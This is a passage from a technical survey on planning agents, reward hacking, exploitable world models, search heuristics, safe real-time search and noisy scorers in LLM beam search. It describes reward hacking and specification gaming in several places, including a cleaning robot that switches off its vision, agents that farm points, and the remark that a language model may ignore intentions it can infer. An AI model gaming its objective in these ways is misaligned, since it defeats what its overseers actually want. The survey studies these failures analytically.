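Their first theorem is that safe proxies of this sort disappear once the agent can choose from a continuous range of policies. For example, the proxy that ignores the kitchen is no longer safe if the robot can act at random. A policy that cleans the attic with probability 0.5 and does nothing else gets 0.5 on both measures. A policy that always cleans the kitchen gets a proxy reward of 0 and a true reward of 1, so the proxy ranks it below the first policy even though its true reward is higher. The theorem covers any set of policies that contains an "open" region, roughly one where every policy can change slightly in any direction without leaving the region. On such a set, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or if one of them gives every policy the same value.

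The proof uses the fact that a policy's expected reward is a weighted sum of how often the policy takes each action in each state, with later steps discounted. The weights are the rewards. Unless two reward functions favour exactly the same changes of policy, some small change raises expected reward under one and lowers it under the other. The theorem still holds if the agent considers only near-optimal policies, or only nearly deterministic ones.

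The second theorem covers finite sets of policies. For any true reward, it guarantees at least one unhackable proxy that neither copies the true ranking nor gives every policy the same value. The original statement required only two policies that behave differently. A later paper, discussed below, found that the policies' visit counts (how often each policy takes each action in each state) must also not all lie on a single line, though this correction is minor in practice.

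The second theorem applies to a route planner that picks from a finite list of definite routes, and it is more encouraging for planning than the first. But it shows only that a safe proxy exists. Designers who can't write down the true reward can't check whether their proxy is safe.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, consider this definition too strict, since almost every useful proxy fails it. Their definition starts from a base policy, such as ordinary human driving. A reward function qualifies as a proxy if it correlates with the true reward in the situations the base policy encounters. Reward hacking occurs if optimising the proxy yields a lower true reward than the base policy does. In their traffic simulator, average speed is a proxy for short journeys because the two are correlated in normal driving. Their definition depends on the result of optimising rather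 than on whether a reversal exists, so it is closer to what an engineer wants to know. It also excludes rewards that were never sensible stand-ins, such as the true reward with its sign reversed.

### The same reversal from a wrong world model

At the canteen the cost formula was fine and the forecast was wrong. Bhamidipaty, Whitammer and colleagues (2026), in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*, carry the idea of a reversal over to this case. They keep the reward fixed and compare two transition models, T for the real environment and T′ for the agent's world model. Each gives the probability of every possible next state after every action. The pair is exploitable if some policies π and π′ satisfy

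J_T(π) > J_T(π′) and J_T′(π′) > J_T′(π).

In the wet ramp example, π is taking the lift and π′ is taking the ramp. The lift is better in reality, with a cost of 60 compared with 105 for the ramp, but the ramp is better in the world model, where its cost is only 40 and the lift's is still 60.

Exploitation is provably almost unavoidable on large sets of policies. If the set contains an open region, every pair of transition models is exploitable unless the two rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same value. As with rewards, restricting the agent to nearly optimal or nearly deterministic policies doesn't prevent this.

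Skalse and colleagues' proof doesn't carry over, because changing the transition model changes how often a policy visits each state, whereas changing the reward only changes the weights on those visits. Bhamidipaty and colleagues look at how a policy's value under each model responds to small changes in the policy. If some change raises one value and lowers the other, a small step in that direction and a small step in the opposite direction produce two policies that the models rank in opposite orders. They show that if no such change exists anywhere in the region, the two models must rank every policy the same way. The argument also covers changes to the reward, so the earlier result on reward hacking is a special case.

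Exploitation depends on how the model ranks policies, and the model's accuracy is an imperfect guide to that ranking. In one of their examples, with three states and a single adjustable probability, they mix the true transitions with 30% pure chance. The resulting model is clearly wrong, but it ranks every policy in that small family correctly. A much more accurate model can still rank two policies in the wrong order. For finite sets of policies, they found no counterpart to the theorem that guarantees safe proxies, and nobody yet has a simple condition that rules out exploitation.

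Every case of exploitation can be recast as reward hacking. If a wrong world model reverses the ranking of two policies, there is a wrong reward that reverses the same ranking in the real environment. The proof builds this reward by giving points for whatever the worse policy does more often than the better one. Nobody would have written such a reward, so the result doesn't mean that the canteen should deal with a wet ramp by rewriting its cost formula.

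The reverse doesn't hold, as one of their examples shows. The agent chooses between three policies. One earns a reward at every step, one never earns a reward, and one earns a reward in only one of two states. The policies rank in the same order whatever the transitions are, so no error in a world model can change the ranking. A wrong reward can easily change it, for instance by rewarding the actions that should earn nothing.

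### How far ahead is it safe to plan?

Bhamidipaty and colleagues ignore small reversals to get a more useful guarantee. They call a pair of models ε-exploitable if there are two policies where one is better by more than ε in reality and the other is better by more than ε in the world model. They then derive a safe horizon, a planning length within which reversals this large can't occur.

The length here is an effective one. Many planners multiply a reward t steps ahead by γᵗ, where γ is a number below 1, so distant rewards count for less. The effective horizon is 1/(1 − γ), which makes it 10 steps when γ is 0.9. Let each step's reward lie between 0 and 1, and let δ be the largest error that the world model makes in the probability of any next-step event, over all states and actions. The safe horizon is

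H = [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] ÷ 2.

If δ is 0.01 and the designers tolerate reversals of up to ε = 1, the worth of one perfect step, then H is 11. Extending H to 101 with the same tolerance requires a δ of 0.0001, so planning about ten times further ahead requires a model about a hundred times more accurate. The bound is tight, because for any longer horizon there is an example with a reversal larger than ε. The proof also implies that within the safe horizon, a planner that follows the best policy according to its model loses at most 2ε compared with the best policy in reality.

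The formula is hard to use directly because it applies to finite sets of states and actions, and because δ is the worst error anywhere, which is difficult to establish for a model that predicts from camera images. Shortening the horizon to guard against bad forecasts would also hide more dangers like the delivery robot's blind doorway. The guarantee also doesn't help in the café example, since it assumes that the reward is right.

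### What does "unavoidable" mean?

These theorems prove that a reversal exists somewhere among the available policies, but not that a planner will find it. The two policies might both be so poor that no planner would consider either. They might also differ by only a hundredth of a second, in which case ranking them in the wrong order wouldn't matter.

The definition treats both directions of a reversal alike, though only one is a worry. Skalse and colleagues give the example of an agent that could solve climate change but scores badly at washing dishes. This is a reversal because the proxy undervalues a very good outcome, but an agent learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to come across a way to solve climate change. Skalse and colleagues say that their definition is arguably too strict and that a hackable proxy is far from certain to be hacked.

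The theorems still matter because reversals persist even among policies that score close to the best, which are the ones a good planner compares. Two policies with nearly equal predicted costs may have very different intended costs. The theorems rule out proving that a proxy or a world model is safe for every policy in a large set. Experiments are needed to show whether planners run into harmful reversals, and the gradient-based planner in Agrawal and colleagues' maze did find plans that its model overrated.

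### Is "hacking" a fair word?

Knox and colleagues object that "reward hacking" and "specification gaming" unfairly blame the agent for correctly optimising a flawed formula. Krakovna and colleagues use the term "specification gaming" but also place the fault in the specification, not the learning algorithm. They add that the flipped Lego block is a good sign for someone who only wants to test an optimiser. Dharna and colleagues make the same point about agents trained on the score of NetHack, a dungeon game whose real aim is to fetch an amulet. Many of these agents stayed in the early levels and killed monsters for points, and they had no way of knowing that this was undesirable.

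The objection seems right for the planners described so far. A program that adds up seconds and broken glasses has no information about what a café owes its customers, and a manager who hears that the robot "gamed" its objective may look for a fault in the robot when the fault is in the formula. "Exploited" can mislead in the same way, though it need only mean that the plan with the lowest predicted cost was one whose cost was predicted wrongly. The objection is weaker for a system that does something else even though it can work out from its instructions what people wanted, as a language model sometimes can.

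Researchers also disagree about whether side effects count as specification gaming. Amodei and colleagues treat negative side effects and reward hacking as two separate ways for an objective to go wrong. In their example of a side effect, a robot gets a box across a room but knocks over a vase in its path. In their example of reward hacking, a cleaning robot that earns reward for seeing no mess switches off its own vision and leaves the mess where it is.

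Under Krakovna and colleagues' definition, breaking the vase counts as specification gaming only if the "intended outcome" includes an unbroken vase. It fits Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues' definition more easily, since nobody intended the breakage and the plan scores well. It also fits Skalse and colleagues' definition, because the proxy ranks the path through the vase above the path around it, which the owner prefers.

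The broad reading suits planning better because most unsafe shortcuts do reach the goal. The café robot delivers its glasses, and a definition that excused it for that reason would miss the main problem. The narrower distinction still helps in choosing a repair. The robot that switches off its vision needs a better measure of the task. For the vase, designers can try a general penalty on disturbing things, without listing every object in the room. Not every side effect is a shortcut. If a route around the vase scored no worse under the robot's cost function, the robot gained nothing by breaking it, and even a tiny penalty would have prevented the damage.

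## When does a search heuristic change which plan is chosen?

The robot that broke the vase had a cost formula that did not include vases. Planners that search a map usually contain a second approximation, the search heuristic h, which estimates the remaining cost. Designers often keep h crude so that a computer can calculate it quickly. A crude h can be harmless, depending on how the planner uses it. Some planners use h only to decide which routes to examine first, while in others it also helps determine which route the agent takes.

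In the delivery robot example, now with the right collision penalty, the corridor costs 20 and the detour costs 14. The corridor's cost includes 10 for the risk at the blind doorway, which the robot reaches after 9 seconds. The heuristic h is the remaining travel time in seconds and ignores danger.

| Place | Cost so far, g | Estimate of the rest, h | f = g + h |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor entrance | 1 | 9 | 10 |
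| Just past the doorway | 19 | 1 | 20 |
| Detour entrance | 1 | 13 | 14 |

A* expands the corridor entrance first because it has the lowest f. But f rises to 20 past the doorway, so A* switches to the detour entrance, where f is 14, and follows the detour to the goal. The heuristic made A* search the corridor first, but the robot still takes the detour.

Greedy best-first search, which ranks nodes on h alone, returns the corridor because the h values 9 and then 1 are both lower than 13. It uses the same map, step costs and h as A*, but never compares the costs of the two routes.

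### What admissibility guarantees

A heuristic is admissible if h(s) ≤ h*(s) for every state s, where h*(s) is the lowest cost at which the agent can really get from s to the goal. Nobody can check this directly without knowing h*. Pereira, Corrêa and colleagues (2026), in *LeanPlan*, use two simpler conditions that together imply it. The heuristic must be goal-aware, meaning that it is zero at every goal, and it must be consistent, meaning that

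h(s) ≤ c(s, s′) + h(s′)

for every step from s to s′, where c(s, s′) is the cost of that step. A consistent h can fall by no more than the cost of each step. It has to fall to zero by the time the agent reaches the goal, so the whole route must cost at least as much as h predicted at the start.

To see why A* with an admissible h returns the lowest-cost plan, suppose it is about to return the corridor, which costs 20, when the detour costs only 14. Some node on the detour must still be open. Its g is the cost of reaching it, and its h is at most the remaining cost, so its f is at most 14. A* always expands the open node with the lowest f, so it would have expanded that node before returning the corridor.

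The argument fails if h is too high. If h at the detour entrance were 20 instead of 13, f there would be 21. A* would then return the corridor without looking further along the detour, so the heuristic would have changed which plan was chosen.

A*'s optimality guarantee applies only to the sum of the step costs. If the designers forget to include collisions in those costs, passing the doorway adds no extra cost, and remaining travel time becomes a perfect heuristic. A* then returns the corridor route, which is provably the lowest-cost route on that map. Improving a weaker heuristic would only help A* find the same route sooner.

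The gain in speed can be large. Goldberg and Harrelson (2005), in *Computing the Shortest Path*, tightened the estimates for road maps by storing distances to a few landmarks. Their search typically examined only about 10,000 junctions to find a route through 1,000 of them on a map with 3 million. They also prove that raising a consistent heuristic never makes A* examine a junction it would otherwise have skipped, provided the heuristic stays consistent and ties are broken in a fixed way.

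### Why every route shifts by the same amount

There is another way to see that h need not affect the choice. Replace the cost of every step from u to v by

c′(u, v) = c(u, v) + h(v) − h(u).

Now add up the new costs along a route s₀, s₁, …, sₙ. The estimate for each state along the way appears twice, with a plus sign when the agent arrives and a minus sign when it leaves, so these terms cancel. What remains is

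total of c′ = total of c + h(sₙ) − h(s₀).

Every route from the same start to the same goal therefore changes by the same amount, and the lowest-cost route stays the same. In the example, h is 10 at the start and 0 at the goal, so each route's total falls by 10. The corridor's three step costs change from 1, 18 and 1 to 0, 10 and 0, which lowers its total from 20 to 10. The detour's two step costs change from 1 and 13 to 4 and 0, which lowers its total from 14 to 4.

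Goldberg and Harrelson call these the reduced costs and point out that A* is equivalent to running Dijkstra's algorithm on them. Dijkstra's algorithm always expands the node with the lowest path cost, and it is guaranteed to work if no cost is negative. Consistency means that the reduced costs meet this condition.

The identity holds for any h. With the inflated estimate of 20 at the detour entrance, the detour's steps cost 11 and −7, which still add up to 4. A* gets the wrong answer because it stops before reaching the step that costs −7.

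Designers therefore can't make a planner avoid danger by adding a penalty that works like h, rising as the robot approaches a hazard and falling again as it leaves. Soualhi and colleagues' penalty for changes in a pedestrian's discomfort has nearly this form, so it cancels over a whole route. *A Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Guided Search Framework* (2026) proposes building a safety calculation into both the heuristic and the rule for discarding nodes. If the heuristic is admissible and the search runs until it has proved its plan has the lowest cost, only the discarding rule can change the outcome.

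The cancellation also requires all plans to end in states with the same h. A planner that looks five seconds ahead compares plans that end in different places, so the value of h at the end of each plan affects the choice.

*Dijkstra as an Oracle for Online Stochastic Shortest Path Navigation* (2026) describes an early experiment with optimistic value iteration, a method that assumes untried actions have low costs. The method steered the agent towards the crash state, which had the same future cost as the goal, zero, because nothing happens after a crash. The researchers corrected this by adding a penalty for dead ends. Their own route planner uses a map with no steps into the crash state, which they consider more robust than relying on a learned estimate that failure has a high cost.

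### Progress bonuses

Reinforcement learning has a version of the same identity. An agent that earns a reward only at the goal may take a long time to find it, so researchers often add "shaping" rewards for progress. Ng, Harada and Russell worked out in 1999 which of these leave the best behaviour unchanged, and Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, sets out their argument. Choose any function Φ of the state, called a potential, and add

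F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for moving from s to s′, where γ is the discount factor. If γ is 1 and Φ is −h, this is the change in step costs from above with its sign reversed.

The bonuses still cancel under discounting. The bonus at step t is multiplied by γᵗ, so it contributes γᵗ⁺¹Φ(sₜ₊₁), which the next step subtracts. Only −Φ(s₀) is left, whatever the agent does. When γ is 1, this requires Φ to be zero in the state that ends the task. Since every policy's return shifts by the same amount, near-optimal policies also stay near-optimal.

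According to *Calculus on MDPs* (2022), potential-based shaping is the only kind of added reward that preserves the best policies whatever the environment's dynamics. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* shows that a learner given these bonuses makes the same updates as one without them that starts with the potential Φ added to its value estimates. The potential is therefore a first guess that experience can correct.

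Many progress bonuses don't have this form because they reward progress but don't penalize losing it. In Klassen's example, a bicycle moves along a row of four places, losing 1 point for each step and gaining 100 for the last move to the goal.

| Reward scheme | Step forward | Step back | Forward and back |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bonus | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| +3 for a step forward | +2 | −1 | +1 |
| +3 forward, −3 back | +2 | −4 | −2 |

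With the one-sided bonus, riding straight from the first place to the goal earns 2 + 2 + 2 + 100 = 106. Each trip forward and back along the way adds 1, so a planner limited to 20 steps would make eight such trips before finishing, for a total of 114. With no limit and no discounting, it would earn more by never finishing. Charging 3 for each step back restores the original loss of 2 on a round trip, so the planner goes straight to the goal.

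*Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (Randløv and Alstrøm, 1998, quoted in Klassen) describes an agent that received a shaping reward for driving towards the goal but no punishment for driving away. It drove in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point, earning a reward on one half of each circle and losing nothing on the other. Researchers who train self-driving cars also add shaping rewards, so the problem isn't confined to early experiments.

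### Heuristics that ignore harmful effects

A planner that has to stack crates or tighten nuts can't use straight-line distance as a heuristic. Such planners often describe a state as a list of facts. Each action has preconditions, which must be true before the agent can take it, and taking the action adds some facts and deletes others. For example, driving a van might add "van at depot" and delete "van at shop".

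Hoffmann and Nebel (2001), in *The FF Planning System*, compute an estimate by solving an easier version of the problem in which actions never delete anything. The van can then be at the depot and the shop at once, and fuel never runs out. The solution is called a relaxed plan, and its length is h. Any real plan would also work in the easier version, so the shortest relaxed plan is never longer than the shortest real one. FF uses a relaxed plan it can find quickly, which may not be the shortest.

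Deleted facts are often the ones that matter for safety, because they include everything an action uses up, breaks or makes impossible. A standard test problem called Spanner shows what can go wrong. A worker walks along a one-way path to a gate with loose nuts, picking up spanners on the way, and each spanner can tighten only one nut. Suppose the gate has three loose nuts and is four steps away, and the worker has one spanner and stands next to two more.

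In the relaxed version a spanner never wears out, so one is enough, and h is 4 steps + 3 nuts = 7. Picking up another spanner leaves h at 7, while walking on lowers it to 6. But a worker who walks on can't come back for the other spanners, and so can never finish the job. A state from which the goal can't be reached is called a dead end, and its true remaining cost is infinite.

Admissibility does not protect against this error, because it only rules out estimates that are too high. An estimate of 6 is admissible even when the true cost is infinite. A* can prove that its plan has the lowest cost because h never overestimates, but the same property makes h an unreliable measure of danger when an agent acts on it directly.

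*Where 'Ignoring Delete Lists' Works* (2011) calls a dead end recognised if the heuristic value h is infinite there and unrecognised otherwise. If the relaxed problem has no solution, neither does the real one, so an infinite value always indicates a dead end. A state with a finite value may still be one. There are no dead ends if the agent can undo all its actions, but some test problems contain unrecognised ones. One example is a lift problem that restricts the direction of travel and who may enter which floor. In some problem families, unrecognised dead ends can be arbitrarily deep, meaning that the agent can pass through any number of dead-end states while h stays finite. Looking a fixed number of steps ahead may therefore fail to detect them.

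FF searches by "enforced hill-climbing". It looks for a nearby state with a lower h, commits to it and never backtracks. On the path to the gate, this produces a partial plan in which the agent walks past the spanners. *The Metric-FF Planning System* (2011), which extends FF to problems with numbers, explains that if hill-climbing gets stuck, the planner starts over with a complete search. The mistake wastes only some computing time, because the agent hasn't moved yet.

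### Acting before the search ends

A moving robot often has to choose its next action before it has found a complete route. In real-time search, it examines as many states as time allows, heads for the one with the lowest g + h, and searches again from there. Because the route is still unfinished when the robot acts, h affects which action it chooses.

If an agent can reverse every move, a bad heuristic h only wastes time. Hernández and Baier (2012), in *Avoiding and Escaping Depressions in Real-Time Heuristic Search*, study regions where h is misleadingly low. An agent can keep revisiting the same states in such a region until it has raised its estimates enough to leave. Their analysis assumes that every move can be undone at the same cost.

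*Avoiding Dead Ends in Real-Time Heuristic Search* (Cserna, Doyle and colleagues, 2018) drops that assumption. One of its tests is a grid racetrack where a car can change its speed in each direction by at most 1 per time step. The heuristic is the distance to the goal divided by the highest speed the car could reach. It is admissible, yet the paper calls it "inherently dangerous" because it favours states near the goal, and the car is likely to be going fast when it reaches them.

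A car moving at 6 cells per step, for instance, covers another 5 + 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 15 cells while braking to a stop. If there is a wall 10 cells ahead and no room to swerve, the car is already in a dead end, even though it hasn't hit anything and its h (the estimated cost to the goal) is very low.

In the other test, an agent crosses a 50-by-50 grid full of moving obstacles, with a few bunkers that obstacles can't enter. Agents using LSS-LRTA*, a standard real-time search method, crashed in a significant fraction of runs on both tests. More search time reduced the crashes but didn't eliminate them, even when the method could examine 1,000 states during each action.

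The proposed remedy is an algorithm called SafeRTS. Its user supplies a test that marks some states as safe, meaning that the agent can probably still reach the goal from them. On the racetrack, these are the states where the car is standing still, and in traffic they are the bunkers. The user also supplies a second heuristic that estimates the number of steps to the nearest safe state. For the car, this estimate is its speed, which equals the number of steps it needs to stop.

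1. Search towards the goal with A* for a few states, initially ten.
2. Take the most promising state found and search from it for a path to a safe state, with the same allowance. That path is a backup plan.
3. If the search succeeds, reset the allowance to ten. If it fails, double it. Go back to step 1 until time runs out.
4. Pick the most promising unfinished route that contains a state with a backup plan, and commit to it only as far as the last such state.
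5. If there is no such route, stay put if the agent can.

SafeRTS resembles the rule that a robot with a short planning horizon must always be able to brake, except that it searches for the escape route and can use any kind of safe state. It never failed in either test, and in traffic it took almost as little time as an idealised A*. Searching specifically for backup plans worked better than watching for safe states that turned up during an ordinary search.

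*Improved Safe Real-time Heuristic Search* (Cserna, Gall and Ruml, 2019) proves that finishing exploration before looking for backup plans is more efficient. If SafeRTS looks for them while still exploring, it can spend time proving a state safe that the search then moves beyond. The paper tests this on a task called Airspace, where flying higher is faster but obstacles fill 5% of the space above the lowest levels. An agent flying level at altitude 10 has about a 40% chance of hitting an obstacle in one step. About 70% of the states at altitude 10 still allow a return to safety, compared with 6% at altitude 19.

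The new framework, RTFS, flew faster than SafeRTS in Airspace. On the racetrack, RTFS drove faster, but SafeRTS often reached the goal sooner. The traffic results were inconclusive. Neither method hit a dead end in any run. In Airspace, using 90% of the planning time for backup plans rather than 50% made the agent faster, because it could use high altitudes only if it could prove there was a way down. Combining this change with a slightly greedier search doubled performance.

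The proof that SafeRTS keeps an agent safe and gets it to the goal requires finitely many states, an admissible and consistent h, and a positive minimum cost for every step. The start and the goal must be safe, and the agent must be able to stay put in every safe state and to reach the goal from it. The proof covers a slightly different version of step 4 from the one that did best in the experiments. The traffic test breaks some of these assumptions, since the agent doesn't always start in a bunker, so the perfect record there is only an experimental result.

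Some assumptions of this sort are unavoidable. Suppose a one-way road forks, and one branch leads to the goal while the other leads to a dead end. If the branches look identical for one state further than the planner can search, the planner can only guess which to take. Cserna and colleagues use this example to prove that no algorithm can stay safe in every environment.

"Safe" here also means only that the agent can still reach its goal. The café robot that forced a wheelchair user to back down the ramp was never in a dead end, so SafeRTS would not have rejected its route. To prevent that kind of harm, the designers would have to include it in the step costs or remove the action that causes it from the planner's options.

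### A distance that stops growing

Planners that use learned world models also act on estimates of what remains. The *LeWorldModel* planner looks 25 time steps ahead and measures the distance between the vectors representing the predicted final state and the goal. If the goal is 100 steps away, no plan reaches it, and the remaining distance serves as the heuristic h. The planner minimizes only this distance, so errors in it directly affect which plan it chooses.

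In *The Objective Is the Bottleneck*, Singh (2026) tested a reproduction of this planner in TwoRoom, a simulated pair of rooms joined by a door. The planner reached 94% of goals that were 25 steps away but only 26% of those 100 steps away. The world model's predictions seem an unlikely cause of this drop, because they stayed accurate. Even 75 steps ahead, their error was only 19% as large as that of a forecast that nothing moves.

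The fault was in the planner's distance measure, which compared lists of numbers. Singh checked this measure against the true distance between positions in the rooms. The measured distance rose with the true distance for nearby places, levelled off at about 80 units and fell slightly beyond about 120. A planner far from its goal could therefore lower its cost by moving further away. In 26 of the 37 failures, the agent ended up further from the goal than it started.

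Singh then replaced the cost without changing the world model. One replacement decodes the agent's position from the list of numbers and measures the straight-line distance to the goal. The other is a small network trained on recorded trips to estimate the number of steps between two images.

| Cost | Correlation with straight-line distance | Extra charge when the wall is in the way | Goals reached at 100 steps |
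|---|---|---|---|
| Original distance | 0.43 | −4% | 26% |
| Decoded position | 0.99 | 0% | 88% |
| Learned number of steps | 0.82 | +24% | 98% |

The learned cost predicted straight-line distance less accurately than the decoded position did, but it worked better for planning because it assigned higher values to places on the far side of the wall. A planner needs an estimate of how hard a place is to reach, and straight-line distance ignores the wall. With the learned cost, the planner also reached 98% of the goals at 25 steps, so its success no longer depended on how far away the goal was.

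A learned cost can be unreliable when the world model's imagined states drift away from the real ones, because the cost network has to judge those imagined states. On the released *LeWorldModel* weights, where this drift occurred, success at 100 steps was 14% with the original distance, 70% with the decoded position and only 34% with the learned cost. Training the network on imagined states as well reduced its error but didn't close the gap.

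Singh compared four trained world models, and long-distance success followed the quality of the distance measure exactly. Among the three whose prediction error he lists, the least accurate predictor was the best long-distance planner, so choosing a model by its accuracy would have been a mistake here. The sample is small and comes from one environment, with one training run per model, so it doesn't show that accuracy and a good distance measure usually conflict.

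### Heuristics written by language models

Language models can now write good heuristics for new kinds of problem, which used to take an expert. In *LLM-Evolved Domain-Independent Heuristics for Symbolic AI Planning*, Gestrin and Seipp (2026) had language models repeatedly rewrite heuristic programs and kept the ones that performed best. Their best program solved more tasks than any established heuristic they tested on kinds of problem not used in the selection.

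They note that the programs inherit the soundness and completeness of the search that uses them. Soundness means any plan the search returns reaches the goal in the model, and completeness means the search finds a plan if one exists. Neither property guarantees a low-cost plan. Gestrin and Seipp used greedy best-first search, the method that sent the delivery robot down the corridor, so the heuristic determines which valid plan the search finds first.

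*Hierarchical Task Network Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics* (Meneguzzi, Buchweitz and colleagues, 2026) studies planners that break large tasks into smaller ones. The planner never discards an option because of its heuristic value, even if that value is infinite. An error in the LLM-generated heuristic can therefore slow the search but can't rule out the only plan. It can still change which plan the planner returns when there are several. These heuristics worked best with greedy search.

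LeanPlan, the system by Pereira and colleagues, offers a much stronger guarantee. A language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, writes a heuristic together with a proof that it is admissible, and the proof checker Lean verifies the proof. One of the heuristics is for a lift that carries passengers to their floors:

h = 2 × (passengers waiting) + (passengers aboard) + (other floors the lift must visit).

Each person waiting needs two actions, getting in and getting out, while each person aboard needs only the second. With two people waiting, one aboard and three floors to visit, h is 4 + 1 + 3 = 8. The proof shows that no single action can lower h by more than 1 and that h is zero once everyone has arrived. Since every action costs 1, h meets the two conditions for admissibility given earlier.

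A separate program rechecks the files rather than relying on the language model's report of success. It rejects any that add new axioms or use Lean commands that skip part of a proof. The new heuristic must also beat a leading planner called Scorpion on the training tasks, because a heuristic that always returns zero is provably admissible but useless.

In tests on 13 kinds of problem, LeanPlan solved 348 of 1,170 tasks and Scorpion solved 272. The largest gain came on the Spanner problem, where LeanPlan solved 72 of 90 tasks and Scorpion solved 30. Pereira and colleagues credit the gain to a test that a language model wrote into the heuristic. The test counts the spanners the worker is carrying or can still reach, and the search abandons any state with fewer of these spanners than loose nuts.

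The proof covers tasks of any size that pass a set of checks on their objects, starting state and goal. LeanPlan does not use the heuristic on a task that fails these checks, which happened three times in the tests. On tasks that pass, any plan that A* returns is valid in the model, and no other plan has a lower cost. LeanPlan has no corresponding certificate for dead ends, so when it finds no plan, it doesn't report that none exists.

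Every action in LeanPlan costs 1, so the lowest-cost plan is the one with the fewest actions, and a dangerous action costs the same as a harmless one. Designers could keep a robot out of the corridor only by making the corridor impossible to enter. Pereira and colleagues warn that an inaccurate model can still yield unsafe plans.

A set of competition problems about robots that paint floor tiles contained an inaccuracy of this kind. The starting state of one task listed a tile as clear although a robot was standing on it, so a valid plan could have sent a second robot onto the same tile. LeanPlan's checks caught the contradiction, and the organisers corrected the task. If the task had left the first robot out, the checks would have found no contradiction.

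## Why can more search produce a worse plan?

Examining more routes takes an A* planner more time, but doesn't lead it to a worse plan if the step costs on its map are right. Most planners have no such assurance, because they have to estimate what each plan will cost. A longer search gives them more chances to find a good plan, but also more chances to find one whose cost they have underestimated.

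Suppose the delivery robot works in a large building with one quiet detour, which costs 16, and many routes through busy corridors. Each busy route has a true cost of 20, including the risk of a collision. The planner is given the exact cost of the detour but estimates the cost of each busy route. Its estimates are right on average, and their errors are independent and follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2. It chooses the route with the lowest known or estimated cost.

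| Busy routes compared | Lowest estimate among them, on average | Chance that the robot takes a busy route | True cost of its choice, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.0 | 2% | 16.1 |
| 10 | 16.9 | 21% | 16.8 |
| 100 | 15.0 | 90% | 19.6 |
| 1,000 | 13.5 | nearly 100% | 20.0 |

Although each estimate is unbiased, the lowest of a hundred is almost certain to be too low. This selection effect is often called the optimizer's curse.

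The extra routes do harm here because all of them are worse than the detour. If a few of them had a true cost of 5, a longer search would probably find one and produce a better plan. The effect of searching longer therefore depends on both the size of the errors and the quality of the extra plans it finds.

### How many candidates can a noisy scorer handle?

Dalal and colleagues derived a limit for beam search, in which a language model writes candidate steps of reasoning and a scorer picks the ones to keep. Higher scores are better here, so the danger is a score that is too high. They make three assumptions:

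- Each score is the candidate's true quality plus a random error. The errors are independent and follow the same bell curve, with standard deviation σ.
- Exactly one of the n candidates is correct, and the other n − 1 are equally bad.
- The correct candidate's true quality is higher than the others' by Δ.

The correct candidate gets one score, which is right on average. The best-scoring wrong candidate is the luckiest of n − 1, so its score is too high by about

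σ√(2 log(n − 1)),

where log is the natural logarithm. Once this bonus exceeds Δ, the best-scoring wrong candidate beats the correct one on average. Setting the two equal and solving for n gives the largest useful pool,

n̂ = 1 + exp(Δ²/2σ²).

A beam of width k produces k² candidates at each step, so the largest useful width is the square root of n̂, rounded down.

| Δ/σ | Largest useful pool | Largest useful beam width |
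|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 3 | 1 |
| 2 | about 8 | 2 |
| 3 | about 91 | 9 |
| 4 | about 2,982 | 54 |

Halving the scorer's noise moves a system from the second row to the fourth, so a better scorer can help far more than a wider search.

The limit is conservative for two reasons. Beam search keeps k candidates, so it loses the correct one only if at least k wrong ones outscore it. The square-root formula also overstates the bonus in small pools. With 15 wrong candidates, it gives 2.3σ, while the true average is about 1.7σ. Dalal and colleagues write in one place that performance may degrade beyond the limit and in another that it is expected to, but their assumptions support only the first claim.

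They tested two scorers on 5,975 questions in ten subjects, using three small language models. One scorer was perplexity, which measures how predictable a text is to a language model and needs no extra training. The other was a process reward model trained to judge steps of mathematical reasoning. The table shows the percentage of questions answered correctly with a single sample per step and with a beam of width 4.

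| Model | Perplexity, single sample | Perplexity, width 4 | Trained scorer, single sample | Trained scorer, width 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.3 | 71.4 | 71.7 | 75.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 59.7 | 54.3 | 59.2 | 65.4 |
| Mistral-7B | 42.4 | 38.5 | 42.3 | 51.2 |

Wider search improved all three models when they used the trained scorer, but with perplexity it helped none and two got worse. The standard errors at width 4 range from 1.3 to 3.7 points, so the individual drops are not conclusive, but the contrast between the scorers is consistent.

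This is better evidence that the scorer matters than that the formula is right. Dalal and colleagues inferred from their results which side of the limit each scorer was on, without measuring Δ or σ. They also stopped at width 4, where one test of one subject took about a week on a single graphics processor, so they did not find the width at which the trained scorer stops helping.

If the drops for Llama and Mistral are real, independent noise probably doesn't explain them. As long as correct steps score higher on average, choosing by a score with independent noise is at least as good as choosing at random from the same candidates. A scorer can do worse than random only if it systematically gives wrong steps better scores. Perplexity might do this because a fluent wrong step can score better than a correct one that is awkwardly worded.

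The result also depends on the assumption that only one candidate is correct. If every new candidate had the same fixed chance of being correct, a larger pool would contain more correct ones. With this kind of noise, the top-scoring candidate would then be more likely to be correct, so more search would always help. The formula fits problems where nearly all extra candidates are wrong, like the extra routes in the robot's building.

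Designers can still check whether a scorer is good enough. When Mistral answered biology questions, the top two perplexity scores differed by less than 0.1 in 44% of 2,770 selections, so many of those choices were close to random. Dalal and colleagues recommend looking at these margins and comparing width 2 with a single sample on a small set of questions before widening the search.

### One bad choice in a long solution

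Beam search can't return to a candidate it has discarded, so a mistake early in a solution may be permanent. Joo and Klabjan (2026), in *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide*, studied how often this happens. They call a partial solution viable if it can still lead to the correct answer. For a search that keeps only the top-scoring candidate, they prove that the chance of picking a non-viable one at a given step is at least

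Φ(a)^V × [1 − Φ(a + Γ/σ)^N]

for any number a. Here V and N are the numbers of viable and non-viable candidates, Γ is the largest advantage that any viable candidate has over any non-viable one before the random errors, and Φ(x) is the chance that a draw from a standard bell curve falls below x. The first factor is the chance that every viable candidate's error stays below a cutoff. The second is the chance that at least one non-viable candidate gets an error large enough to overtake them all.

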